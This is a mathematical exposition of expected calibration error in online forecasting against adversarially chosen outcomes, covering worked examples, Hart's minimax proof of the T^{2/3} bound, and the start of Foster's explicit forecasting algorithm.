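# Expected calibration error in online forecasting: finite-sample bounds for adversarially chosen outcomes

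## The forecasting game and the definition of the error

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gave a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she announces. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a record of forecasts departs from this. In online forecasting, the forecaster makes one forecast at a time and learns each outcome before making the next. The theory makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from. They may follow a stable pattern, drift, or be chosen by an opponent who is trying to increase her calibration error.

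Research since the 1990s in statistics, game theory and computer science has shown that a forecaster who randomizes can keep the error small relative to the number of forecasts, whatever the outcomes. The smallest total error a forecaster can guarantee over $T$ forecasts is still unknown. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) proved in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* that no forecaster can guarantee a total below the order of $T^{0.54389}$. Dai and Fishelson (2026) proved in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* that some forecaster can guarantee a total of order $T^{0.662942288}$.

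### One round of play

A forecaster and an adversary play T rounds. The number T is the horizon. Round t goes as follows:

1. The forecaster picks a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1, possibly at random.
2. The adversary, without seeing $p_t$, picks the outcome $y_t$, which is 0 or 1. This choice may be random too.
3. Both choices become public, and play moves to round t + 1.

Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin and states 0.4 on heads and 0.6 on tails. The adversary may know this rule and everything that follows from it, but not the result of the current toss. Hiding the toss matters because if the forecaster never randomizes, the adversary can predict each forecast and force an error proportional to T.

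The conditional mean $e_t$ is the probability, given the history so far, that the adversary sets $y_t$ to 1. The forecaster does not see $e_t$. If the adversary does not randomize, $e_t$ is 0 or 1.

An adaptive adversary picks each outcome knowing all earlier forecasts and outcomes. An oblivious adversary cannot let the outcomes depend on the forecasts made, so his strategy is a probability distribution over sequences of T zeros and ones, and he could draw the whole sequence before the game begins. An oblivious adversary is the natural model for weather, because forecasts do not affect whether it rains. A published forecast of a bank run can change what depositors do, so an adaptive adversary fits better there.

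An oblivious adversary can know the forecaster's method. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) constructs an oblivious adversary who simulates the whole game beforehand against the forecaster's average prediction and then commits to the resulting outcomes. Every oblivious adversary is also an adaptive one who ignores the forecasts, so a guarantee against adaptive adversaries also covers oblivious ones. It also follows that an adaptive adversary can force any error that an oblivious one can.

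### Bins, residuals and a ten-round example

All the rounds on which the forecaster stated the same probability p form a bin. The bin residual is the sum, over those rounds, of outcome minus forecast:

$$R(p) = \sum_{t:\,p_t = p} (y_t - p).$$

If the forecaster stated p on n(p) rounds, then R(p) is the number of ones that occurred on them minus the number p·n(p) that the forecast implied. A positive residual means that ones came up more often than stated, a negative one that they came up less often. The calibration error adds up the sizes of the residuals and ignores their signs:

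$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_p |R(p)|.$$

Only probabilities that the forecaster used contribute to the error, and there are at most T of them. The error is zero exactly when the frequency of ones in every bin equals the bin's label.

Take a game of ten rounds in which the forecaster states 0.3 five times, 0.7 four times and 0.5 once.

| Forecast p | Rounds | Ones that occurred | Ones implied by p | Residual R(p) |
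|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The calibration error is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.8. Dividing by the horizon gives the average calibration error, which is 0.18 here and always lies between 0 and 1. Both numbers depend only on how many rounds and how many ones fall in each bin, not on the order of the rounds. The order still matters a great deal to the players, who react to what has happened so far.

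With their signs kept, the residuals sum to 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.2, the difference between the five ones that occurred and the 4.8 that the forecasts implied. This small total makes the forecaster look excellent because errors in opposite directions cancel. The forecasts of 0.3 were too low and the forecasts of 0.7 were too high, and someone who acted on either isn't helped by the opposite error in the other. The definition therefore takes absolute values before adding, so that errors in different bins can't cancel.

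A small signed sum proves little about the quality of the forecasts. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, use as a first exercise a method that shows this. The forecaster states 0 in round 1 and then always forecasts the previous outcome. All the terms of the signed sum cancel except the last outcome, so the sum is never more than 1, for any sequence of any length. Suppose the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1 for ten rounds, starting with 0. From round 2 on, the forecaster is certain of the wrong outcome every time. The bin for 0 has a residual of 5 and the bin for 1 has a residual of −4, so the calibration error is 9 out of a possible 10, while the signed sum is 1.

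The single forecast of 0.5 in the table adds 0.5 to the error whether or not the event happens, because one event cannot happen half the time. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, remark that the intuitive definition of calibration is meaningless if no forecast ever recurs. They therefore restrict the forecaster to a finite set of probabilities fixed in advance, as most of the literature does. The number of allowed probabilities, m, is the number of bins available.

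Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, point out that restricting forecasts to a finite set barely increases the error if the set is fine enough, because rounding every forecast to the nearest multiple of 1/T raises the error by at most a constant. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2T), so it shifts the residuals by a total of at most 1/2 over T rounds. It may also merge several bins into one, but merging never increases the sum of the residuals' absolute values, because residuals of opposite sign offset each other. Splitting a bin can increase that sum, so the error can jump when equal forecasts become slightly different.

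### Two meanings of "expected"

The word "expected" does two separate jobs in this subject.

In the name "expected calibration error" it refers to a weighting over bins. Write f(p) for the frequency of ones in the bin of p. Since R(p) equals n(p) times the gap between f(p) and p, the average calibration error is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECE}}{T} = \sum_p \frac{n(p)}{T}\,\bigl|f(p) - p\bigr|,$$

a mean of the gaps in which each bin counts in proportion to its share of the rounds. In the ten-round game the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and the shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.18 again. Anyone who picked one of the ten rounds at random and looked up the gap in its bin would find 0.18 on average. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, contrasts this with the plain sum of the gaps, which depends heavily on how the samples happen to spread over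 the bins. Here the plain sum would be 0.8, and more than half of it would come from the bin with a single round.

Once the ten forecasts and outcomes are recorded, the error is a fixed number. Ji and Gu use "ECE" for the total error, while machine-learning texts use it for the average, which is the total divided by T.

In the theorems, "expected" has its ordinary probabilistic meaning. A randomizing forecaster's forecasts depend on her random draws, and so does her error. The error is therefore a random variable, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound*, and the theorems mostly bound its mean. For example, if a two-round game has outcomes 1 and then 0, and the forecaster tosses a fair coin each round to choose between 0.4 and 0.6, her error depends on how the coins land.

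- If she states 0.4 twice, the residual of that bin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the error is 0.2.
- If she states 0.6 twice, the residual is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the error is again 0.2.
- If she states 0.4 and then 0.6, the residuals are 0.6 and −0.6, and the error is 1.2.
- If she states 0.6 and then 0.4, the residuals are 0.4 and −0.4, and the error is 0.8.

Each case has probability 1/4, so the expected value of the calibration error is 0.6. The error in a single run is never 0.6, and with probability 1/4 it is 1.2.

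The theorems take absolute values within each run before averaging the error over the draws. Averaging the residuals first would give 0.1 for the bin of 0.4 and −0.1 for the bin of 0.6. The total would be much smaller, only 0.2, because mistakes in one possible run could cancel mistakes in another.

The mean is over the forecaster's draws alone if the outcomes are a fixed sequence, and over both players' draws if the adversary also randomizes.

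### The same name in classifier evaluation

ECE is best known as a score for machine-learning classifiers, where *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely used measure of miscalibration. The formula looks nearly the same in online forecasting, but the aim is different.

A classifier labels an input, say a medical image, and attaches a confidence to the label. Whoever tests it wants to know how it would do on the whole population of inputs that it might meet. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines the target as

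$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,\bigl|\Pr(\text{the label is right} \mid \text{confidence } c) - c\bigr|,$$

with the mean running over the distribution of confidences in that population. Nobody has access to the population, so nobody can compute this quantity. The tester takes a sample of labelled examples, groups them into typically ten intervals of confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each interval, and weights the gaps by the number of examples. The result, which the textbook calls ECE, is an estimate.

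The measured error can differ from the true calibration error because of sampling noise or the width of the intervals. Sampling noise leaves some gap between the average output and the frequency of ones in every interval, even for a perfectly calibrated model. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) illustrates the effect of width with a model that outputs 1/4 or 3/4 at random while the true label is an independent fair coin flip. Each output is 1/4 away from the true probability. If both outputs fall in a single interval, the average output and the frequency of ones are both 1/2, so the measured error is zero apart from sampling noise, however large the sample. Narrower intervals would separate the two outputs but leave fewer examples in each interval, which increases the noise.

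No estimator avoids this difficulty altogether. Chatterjee and Barber show this for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If the model's outputs cover some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size there are populations on which the estimator's mean is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, or arbitrarily close to that. At c = 1/2 this is one eighth, on a scale that ends at 1. Estimation requires assumptions, for instance that the model's miscalibration does not change sharply between neighbouring outputs.

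None of this arises in the forecasting game. The T rounds are not a sample from a population, and each bin holds forecasts of exactly one value, so opposite mistakes at 1/4 and 3/4 cannot fall in the same bin. Anyone with the record can compute the error exactly. The residual of 0.5 in the ten-round example is not an estimate and has no margin of error, but it describes only those ten rounds. To conclude something about round 11, one has to assume that the future resembles the past. Perdomo and Recht stress that what one can prove about the realized sequence does not depend on this assumption.

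Qiao and Valiant observe that a classifier under test makes all its predictions in one batch. An online forecaster, by contrast, sees every residual as it builds up and can choose her later forecasts to reduce it.

### From Dawid to Foster and Vohra

The idea of checking stated probabilities against frequencies comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gave the definition that later authors quote. Dawid considers a conceptually infinite run of forecasts, selects the days on which the stated chance of rain was close to some value, and finds the long-run proportion of those days on which it rained. Plotting that proportion against the stated value gives the forecaster's calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal. Dawid liked that this definition makes no reference to a "true" probability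 of rain on a given day, a notion he doubted was meaningful in practice. Likewise, the conditional mean $e_t$ appears in many proofs but not in the definition of the forecasting game's ECE.

Dawid's theorem concerned coherent forecasters, who hold one probability distribution over everything that might happen and derive each day's forecast from it by conditioning on what they have seen. Such a forecaster must assign probability one to being calibrated in the long run. This holds even on a subset of days, provided that the subset is infinite and the choice of each day uses only information available beforehand. Dawid regarded the result as an embarrassment for the theory of coherence, since real forecasters are seldom well calibrated and no sensible forecaster would be certain of being calibrated.

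The certainty also holds only under the forecaster's own beliefs, which may be wrong about the weather. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecaster of this kind, some sequence of weather outcomes would leave it miscalibrated.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) turned the problem into a game against Nature and let the forecaster randomize. By randomizing, she can bring the stated and observed frequencies as close together as she likes on every sequence, with no knowledge of the weather. Nature can prevent this if she does not randomize. The technical report dates from 1991 and the published article from 1998. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that, in between, several journals rejected the paper without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

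Their score squares the gap in each bin before averaging, whereas ECE takes its absolute value. Hart shows that the squared score is at most the ECE and at least the ECE squared, so if either tends to zero, so does the other. In the ten-round game the squared score is 0.046, which lies between 0.18² = 0.0324 and 0.18.

### Finite-sample bounds and how to read them

The 1998 theorem is asymptotic, so it guarantees that the score eventually becomes small but gives no bound for a fixed horizon, such as a thousand days. A finite-sample bound is an inequality that holds at a given horizon. Hart proves that for any positive whole number N, once the horizon is at least N³, some randomizing forecaster keeps the expected value of the average calibration error at or below 1/N against every adversary. A thousand rounds are therefore enough to keep it at or below 0.1, and a million are enough for 0.01.

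The total error is then at most 100 after a thousand rounds and at most 10,000 after a million. Both figures equal $T^{2/3}$, so the exponent of the bound is 2/3. The total keeps growing with the horizon, but a total of order $T^a$ means an average of order $T^{a-1}$, which goes to zero whenever $a$ is below 1. An exponent of 1 is worthless as a guarantee, because each round adds at most 1 to the error and the total never exceeds $T$ anyway.

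The table below sets the exponents from the current bounds beside two round reference values, taking the total to be exactly $T^a$.

| Exponent a | Total after a million rounds | Average | Rounds needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 4 times as many |
| 0.54389 | about 1,830 | 0.0018 | about 4.6 times as many |
| 0.662942288 | about 9,500 | 0.0095 | about 7.8 times as many |
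| 2/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 8 times as many |

Most bounds, unlike Hart's, leave out constant factors. An error is $O(T^a)$ if it is at most $C\,T^a$ and $\Omega(T^a)$ if it is at least $c\,T^a$, where C and c are positive constants that do not depend on T. If both hold with the same exponent, the error is $\Theta(T^a)$, so its rate of growth is known.

In the forecasting game, an O bound, or upper bound, means that a single forecaster can keep the expected error this low against every adversary. An Ω bound, or lower bound, means that for every forecaster there is some adversary who pushes the expected error at least this high. Proving an upper bound therefore requires constructing a forecaster, or at least showing that one exists, while proving a lower bound requires designing an adversary.

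The missing constants can matter at any horizon a real forecaster will reach. The exponent determines which bound is smaller once $T$ is large enough, but $10\sqrt{T}$ stays larger than $T^{2/3}$ until $T$ passes one million. For a forecaster with a thousand days to go, the first is about 316 and the second is 100.

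## Why the error can be bounded with no assumptions about the outcomes

### Forecasts that the adversary can predict

Suppose the forecaster never randomizes, so the history determines each forecast. The adversary can then compute $p_t$ before choosing $y_t$. He sets $y_t = 1$ when $p_t$ is below 1/2, and $y_t = 0$ otherwise.

In a bin whose label p is below 1/2, every outcome is then 1, and every round adds 1 − p to the residual, which is more than 1/2. In a bin whose label is 1/2 or higher, every outcome is 0, and every round adds −p, which is −1/2 or lower. All the terms in a bin have the same sign, so nothing cancels, and

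$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_p |R(p)| \;\ge\; \sum_p \frac{n(p)}{2} = \frac{T}{2}.$$

The average calibration error is therefore at least 1/2 at every horizon. A forecaster who always states 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2, because she has only one bin and each round moves its residual by exactly 1/2. So no deterministic method has a lower worst-case error than always stating 1/2.

The adversary can do this without watching the forecasts because, as Foster and Hart (2018) point out in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, he can simulate a deterministic method himself. Before round 1, he can run the method against his rule and commit to the outcomes the rule produces. So for every deterministic method there is a fixed sequence of zeros and ones on which its average error is at least 1/2.

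Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* credits the impossibility result to two 1985 papers, one by Oakes and one by Dawid. Oakes's paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, uses a milder adversary than the one above. When the forecast is x, this adversary makes it rain with probability f(x), where f(x) is x + 1/2 for x up to 1/2 and 1 − x for larger x. Since f(x) never equals x, the frequency of rain on days with forecast x settles at f(x) rather than x. This is enough to show that no forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence, which was Oakes's aim, but the error can be small. A forecaster who always states 0.51 will see rain on about 49 percent of days, for an average error of about 0.02. The threshold rule, which makes f jump from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2, forces an error of at least 1/2.

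The threshold rule also makes forecasters fail a much coarser test. Belot sorts the days into two groups, those with forecasts below 1/2 and those with forecasts of 1/2 or more, and requires only that the mean of outcome minus forecast tend to zero in each group. Every deterministic method fails this test on most sequences, in a topological sense of "most". However well the forecaster has done so far, a long enough run of threshold outcomes will push the mean to at least 1/4 in the low group or below −1/4 in the high group, and this can happen repeatedly. A coherent forecaster of Dawid's kind nevertheless assigns a total probability of zero to the sequences on which it fails.

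### What hiding the random draw takes away

Randomizing doesn't help if the adversary sees the forecast before he chooses the outcome. He applies the threshold rule to the number the forecaster drew, and the error is at least T/2 in every run. Foster and Hart call forecasts that are revealed this early "leaky".

Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin in each of a thousand rounds to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. If the adversary sees the forecasts, he puts only ones in the 0.49 bin and only zeros in the 0.51 bin, and the error is 510. If he doesn't see them, he has to choose the same outcome, or the same probability of a 1, however the coin lands. Each 1 is then equally likely to fall in either bin, so the numbers of ones in the two bins differ only by chance, typically by no more than about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32.

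The adversary can still choose how often the outcome is 1 overall. If he always plays 1, both residuals are positive and the error is about 500. The forecaster then has to raise her forecasts, and he can respond in turn. It isn't obvious that she can always adjust in time.

Another way to see why randomizing helps is to imagine that the forecaster makes all her draws before the game, which amounts to picking one deterministic method at random from a large collection. Each method does very badly on some sequence of outcomes, but another method may do well on that same sequence. Foster and Vohra, in their 2011 survey, credit the statistician Mark Schervish with the point that the more forecasters a single sequence has to discredit, the more room each of them has to do well.

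The hidden part of the forecast can be very small. In *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, the forecaster randomizes only between two nearly equal values, p and p + ε, so the draw "only hides the last digit of the forecast". The threshold adversary needs that digit when p and p + ε lie on either side of 1/2.

Foster and Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomizes can become approximately calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, even one that depends on earlier forecasts. In a later survey's version of the result, there is a randomized forecasting rule such that, for every ε > 0 and every such sequence, the squared calibration score is below ε with probability above 1 − ε once the number of rounds is large enough.

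Sergiu Hart found a much shorter proof in 1995, and Foster and Vohra included it in their 1998 article. Hart wrote it up formally in 2018 and published it in a Springer volume in 2025. In the proof, he first supposes that the forecaster has a piece of information she really lacks, and shows that this makes the problem easy. He then uses the minimax theorem to show that she can do equally well without it.

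### A forecaster who knows the conditional mean

Suppose the adversary must announce his strategy before the game. The strategy may be randomized, and he keeps his random draws secret. From the strategy and the history, the forecaster can compute the conditional mean $e_t$, the probability that the next outcome is 1.

For example, suppose he tosses a coin once, before round 1, to choose between playing 1 forever and alternating 1, 0, 1, 0. Then $e_1$ is 1, since both plans start with a 1, and $e_2$ is 1/2. If the second outcome is 1, only the first plan remains possible, and $e_3$ is 1.

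The forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into m intervals of equal width and states the midpoint of the interval that contains $e_t$. With ten intervals, her possible forecasts are 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95. If she stated $e_t$ itself, her forecast could be different in every round, and each bin would then hold a single outcome.

Each term of a residual now splits into two parts:

$$y_t - p_t = (e_t - p_t) + (y_t - e_t).$$

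Each term in a residual is the sum of a rounding error and noise, which is the difference between the outcome and its probability. The size of the residual is at most the size of its total rounding error plus the size of its total noise, so bounding the two totals separately is enough.

**Rounding.** An interval has width 1/m, so its midpoint is never further than 1/(2m) from $e_t$. Over T rounds, the rounding errors add up to at most

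$$\frac{T}{2m}.$$

The noise N(p) is the sum of $y_t - e_t$ over the rounds in the bin of p. Bounding its typical size takes three steps.

1. Given the history, $y_t - e_t$ has mean zero, by the definition of $e_t$. Its variance is $e_t(1 - e_t)$, which is at most 1/4.
2. Square N(p) and take the mean. The square contains a product of noise terms for every pair of rounds in the bin. For two different rounds, the mean of the product is zero, because once the history before the later round is known, the earlier noise term is a fixed number and the later one still has mean zero. The history also determines whether the later round belongs to the bin, since the forecast depends only on $e_t$. Only the squares of single terms remain, and each round in the bin adds at most 1/4. So

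$$\mathbb{E}\left[N(p)^2\right] \le \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}[n(p)].$$

3. The mean of |N(p)| is at most the square root of the mean of N(p)². Each bin therefore contributes at most half the square root of its expected count:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|N(p)| \le \tfrac12\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n(p)]}.$$

A bin with an expected count of 100 contributes at most 5, although its noise could in principle add up to nearly 100. Positive and negative noise mostly cancels within a bin. It doesn't cancel between bins, because the calibration error takes each bin's absolute value before adding the bins together, so many small bins contribute more error than a few large ones.

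The expected counts of the m bins sum to T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their square roots is largest when all the bins have the same expected count, T/m. It then equals $m\sqrt{T/m}$, or $\sqrt{mT}$. Adding the rounding cost gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \;\le\; \frac{T}{2m} + \frac12\sqrt{mT}.$$

More bins reduce the rounding cost and increase the noise. For a thousand rounds the bound works out as follows.

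| Bins m | Rounding, at most | Noise, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.8 | 515.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 35.4 | 135.4 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 16 | 31.3 | 63.2 | 94.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 111.8 | 121.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 158.1 | 163.1 |

With $m = T^{1/3}$ bins, both parts equal $T^{2/3}/2$, so the total is $T^{2/3}$. This gives ten bins for a thousand rounds and a hundred for a million. In the table, sixteen bins do slightly better than ten. The best choice is about $(4T)^{1/3}$ bins, which lowers the bound by about 5 percent but leaves the exponent at 2/3.

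The same inequality gives the form in which Hart states the result. Take m = N bins and divide by T. The average error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2N} + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}},$$

and the second term is no larger than the first once T is at least N³. The sum is then at most 1/N.

A more careful analysis of the rounding forecaster would not lower the exponent. Qiao and Valiant describe an adversary who divides the horizon into $T^{1/3}$ equal stretches and uses a different probability in each. With 1,000 rounds, the adversary could use probability 0.05 for the first 100, 0.15 for the next 100, and so on up to 0.95. The forecaster then has no rounding error, but each stretch falls in a separate bin and adds its own noise. The expected error is about 32, and it grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$.

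Against this adversary, the forecaster would do better to ignore what she knows and state 0.5 in all thousand rounds. The high and low stretches would then offset each other in a single bin, and the expected error would be about 10. Stating the midpoint nearest the true probability is therefore convenient for the proof but not always the best strategy, which is why exponents below 2/3 are possible.

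### Removing the knowledge with the minimax theorem

So far, the forecaster has a good reply to each adversary whose strategy she knows. In the actual game, she doesn't know which adversary she faces, so she needs one strategy that works against all of them. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that such a strategy exists.

The theorem applies to zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain, when each player has finitely many deterministic strategies and may randomize among them. If a player can keep her expected loss at or below some number B when she moves second and knows the opponent's randomized strategy, she can also do so without knowing it.

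For example, suppose a forecasting game has a single round and the forecaster chooses between two midpoints, 1/4 and 3/4. The calibration error is then the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

| | Outcome 0 | Outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Forecast 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If the forecaster knows $e_1$, she states 1/4 when $e_1$ is below 1/2 and 3/4 otherwise. Her expected error is largest at $e_1 = 1/2$, where it equals 1/2. If she knows nothing and doesn't randomize, the adversary picks the outcome farther from her forecast and her error is 3/4. If she instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts, her expected error is 1/2 for either outcome, which matches her worst case when she knows $e_1$.

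In the game with T rounds, a deterministic strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's move after every possible history. A randomized strategy is a probability distribution over such plans. Write B for the bound $T/(2m) + \tfrac12\sqrt{mT}$. With F standing for the forecaster's randomized strategies and A for the adversary's, the theorem gives

$$\min_{F}\max_{A}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \;=\; \max_{A}\min_{F}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \;\le\; B.$$

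On the right side of the equation, the adversary commits first, and the forecaster can keep her expected error at or below B by rounding $e_t$. On the left side, the forecaster commits first. Since the two sides are equal, some randomized forecaster keeps the expected error at or below B against every adversary, without knowing $e_t$.

The forecaster doesn't have to draw her whole plan before round 1. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn, a player who remembers the entire history can achieve the same results by drawing a new random forecast in each round, which is how the game is actually played.

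The argument fails if the adversary sees the current forecast before choosing the outcome. The minimax theorem still applies, because the adversary still has finitely many plans, but the first step, in which the forecaster rounds $e_t$, does not work. Hiding the draw guarantees that $e_t$, the probability of a 1, is fixed before she forecasts. If the adversary sees the forecast, that probability depends on it, and she would have to find a forecast $p$ close to $f(p)$, the probability of a 1 when the forecast is $p$. Against the threshold rule no such $p$ exists, because $f(p)$ is 1 for every $p$ below 1/2 and 0 for all the others.

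### Why the game must be finite

The minimax theorem can fail when the players have infinitely many strategies. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the smaller one pays the other a dollar. A player who moves second, knowing the opponent's randomized strategy, can name a number so large that the opponent will almost certainly name a smaller one. Either player can therefore win almost a dollar on average by moving second, and no randomized strategy protects the player who moves first.

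The forecasting game would also be infinite if the forecaster could state any number between 0 and 1. Some versions of the theorem cover infinite games, but they require the payoff to vary more or less continuously with the players' choices. The calibration error doesn't meet this requirement, because it can jump when two equal forecasts become slightly different.

Limiting the forecaster to m midpoints avoids the difficulty. The adversary has two moves per round and the horizon is fixed, so both players have finitely many plans. The result remains general because the limit applies only to the forecaster. A forecaster who may state any number can still use a strategy with ten midpoints, and it gives the same guarantee.

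### Why the proof yields no practical algorithm

The rounding rule in the first step is easy to carry out, but it requires knowing $e_t$. The forecaster in the actual game doesn't know $e_t$ and has to use a randomized strategy instead. The minimax theorem implies that this strategy exists, but the proof doesn't describe it. *Calibeating* (2022) notes that the same is true of minimax proofs of calibration in general.

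In principle a computer could find the strategy, because the game is finite and there are standard methods for solving finite zero-sum games. The obstacle is its size. Foster and Vohra count the forecaster's plans by noting that a plan assigns a forecast to every possible history of outcomes. Before the last round there are $2^T - 1$ such histories, counting the empty one, so with m possible forecasts there are

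$$m^{\,2^T - 1}$$

plans. For ten rounds and two forecasts this is $2^{1023}$, a number with 308 digits. For a thousand rounds and ten forecasts, the number of digits is itself a number with 302 digits. Drawing afresh in each round makes the strategy shorter to write down, but the forecaster still needs a distribution for each history, and the number of histories at least doubles with every round.

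In *Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules*, Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues also bound the value of more general calibration games without constructing a forecaster. They argue that one should know what is attainable before looking for an efficient way to attain it. Calibration research has often gone in the opposite order, and explicit forecasters with an exponent of 2/3 have existed since the 1990s. But the recent improvements below 2/3 began with Hart's two steps. Dai and Fishelson split $y_t - p_t$ into the same two parts, give the forecaster $e_t$, and use the minimax theorem to remove the need for it, but change the forecaster's rule for turning $e_t$ into a forecast. Zhang had to add a separate correction to obtain an efficient forecaster from this kind of argument.

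### What "no distributional assumption" means

Hart's theorem assumes no probabilities for the outcomes, although the proof uses them. The conditional mean $e_t$ comes from an imagined game in which the adversary announces a randomized strategy. The forecaster's resulting strategy has to work against every adversary, including one who doesn't randomize and follows a fixed list of zeros and ones.

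Once a list of outcomes is fixed, the only randomness left is the forecaster's own. With a thousand rounds and ten midpoints, the theorem says that for each of the $2^{1000}$ possible lists, the forecaster's calibration error is at most 100 when averaged over her random draws. Foster and Vohra likewise note that "almost surely" in their theorem refers only to the randomization within the forecasting algorithm.

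A bound that holds for every list of outcomes also holds on average under any probability model, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know which model is right.

Unlike calibration, accuracy can't be guaranteed without assuming something about the source of the outcomes, because no method can predict fair coin tosses well. One common response is to compare the forecaster with the best of some class of rival strategies. Foster and colleagues object that without assumptions the rivals may all do badly, in which case matching them means little. Calibration error can be assessed without rivals. If the outcomes are fair coin tosses, a forecaster who always states 1/2 has an average calibration error close to zero, even though she can't predict any of the tosses.

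The theorem still requires some conditions on the game. Each outcome must be 0 or 1, and in Hart's version the forecaster must know the horizon in advance, since it determines the number of bins. The most demanding condition is that the forecaster's current random draw can't influence the current outcome. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, compare this to any zero-sum game in which the best strategy is random, because such a strategy stops being safe once the opponent learns the actual draw.

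The guarantee requires that each day's outcome not depend on the forecast drawn for that day. Rain meets this condition, but a bank run may not. If depositors react only to forecasts published on earlier days, the guarantee holds, because it allows for an adversary that adapts to past forecasts. If they read this morning's forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money this afternoon, they could in principle behave like the threshold adversary. The forecaster can restore the guarantee by withholding each forecast until the day is over, but the forecast is then useless to anyone who has to decide that day. Deterministic forecasters can bound the error even when depositors see the forecast first, but only under smoother definitions of the error, which count nearby forecasts together.

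The draws must also be unpredictable to the adversary. Most computer programs generate their random numbers by a deterministic rule from a starting value. An adversary who knew the rule and the starting value could compute every forecast in advance and again force an error of at least T/2.

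## How the sums in each bin control the total error

The minimax proof shows that a good forecaster exists but gives no practical way to compute her forecasts. In 1999 the statistician Dean Foster published an algorithm that a person could run with pencil and paper. The forecaster keeps two running totals for each bin and consults them before every round. Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* describes the algorithm as almost identical to one he and Vohra had found in 1991, for which they had only a very long proof. Foster thanks Hart for supplying the short proof.

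Foster proves that the average calibration error eventually falls below any level the forecaster chooses, but doesn't say how quickly. By the same argument, the expected calibration error with $m$ bins is at most $T/(2m) + \sqrt{mT}$ at every horizon $T$, which equals $\tfrac32 T^{2/3}$ when $m = T^{1/3}$.

### Two running totals for each bin

As in the minimax proof, the forecaster divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals and states only their midpoints, so each interval has one bin. Interval i runs from (i − 1)/m to i/m, with midpoint $M_i = (2i-1)/(2m)$, and $n_i$ is the number of rounds in bin i so far.

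The forecaster wants the frequency of ones in each bin to lie inside that bin's interval. The excess $E_i$ compares the ones in the bin with the interval's right edge, and the deficit $D_i$ compares them with its left edge:

$$E_i = \sum_{t:\,p_t = M_i}\Bigl(y_t - \frac{i}{m}\Bigr), \qquad D_i = \sum_{t:\,p_t = M_i}\Bigl(\frac{i-1}{m} - y_t\Bigr).$$

With four bins, for example, the second interval runs from 0.25 to 0.5 and its midpoint is 0.375. If the forecaster has stated 0.375 ten times, the frequency of ones is inside the interval when three, four or five ones have occurred. Seven ones exceed the right edge's count of 5 by 2, and a single one falls short of the left edge's count of 2.5 by 1.5.

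The excess and the deficit of a bin add to $-n_i/m$, so they can't both be positive. The violation $V_i$ is whichever of the two is positive, or zero if neither is.

### Choosing the next forecast

Before each round the forecaster checks the bins and follows two rules.

1. If some bin has no violation, she forecasts its midpoint. A bin she has never used qualifies.
2. If every bin has a violation, she finds two neighbouring bins, i and i + 1, such that the left one has a positive excess and the right one a positive deficit. She then draws her forecast at random:

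$$\Pr(M_i) = \frac{D_{i+1}}{E_i + D_{i+1}}, \qquad \Pr(M_{i+1}) = \frac{E_i}{E_i + D_{i+1}}.$$

The forecaster can always find a pair for the second rule. Every frequency is between 0 and 1. The first interval starts at 0, so the first bin can only have an excess, and the last interval ends at 1, so the last bin can only have a deficit. Somewhere from left to right, a bin with an excess must therefore be followed by one with a deficit.

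Suppose that, for a pair of forecasts, the outcome 1 has occurred more often than the lower forecast predicted when the forecaster stated it, and less often than the higher forecast predicted when she stated that one. She then chooses randomly between the two, giving a higher probability to the forecast whose bin has the smaller calibration violation.

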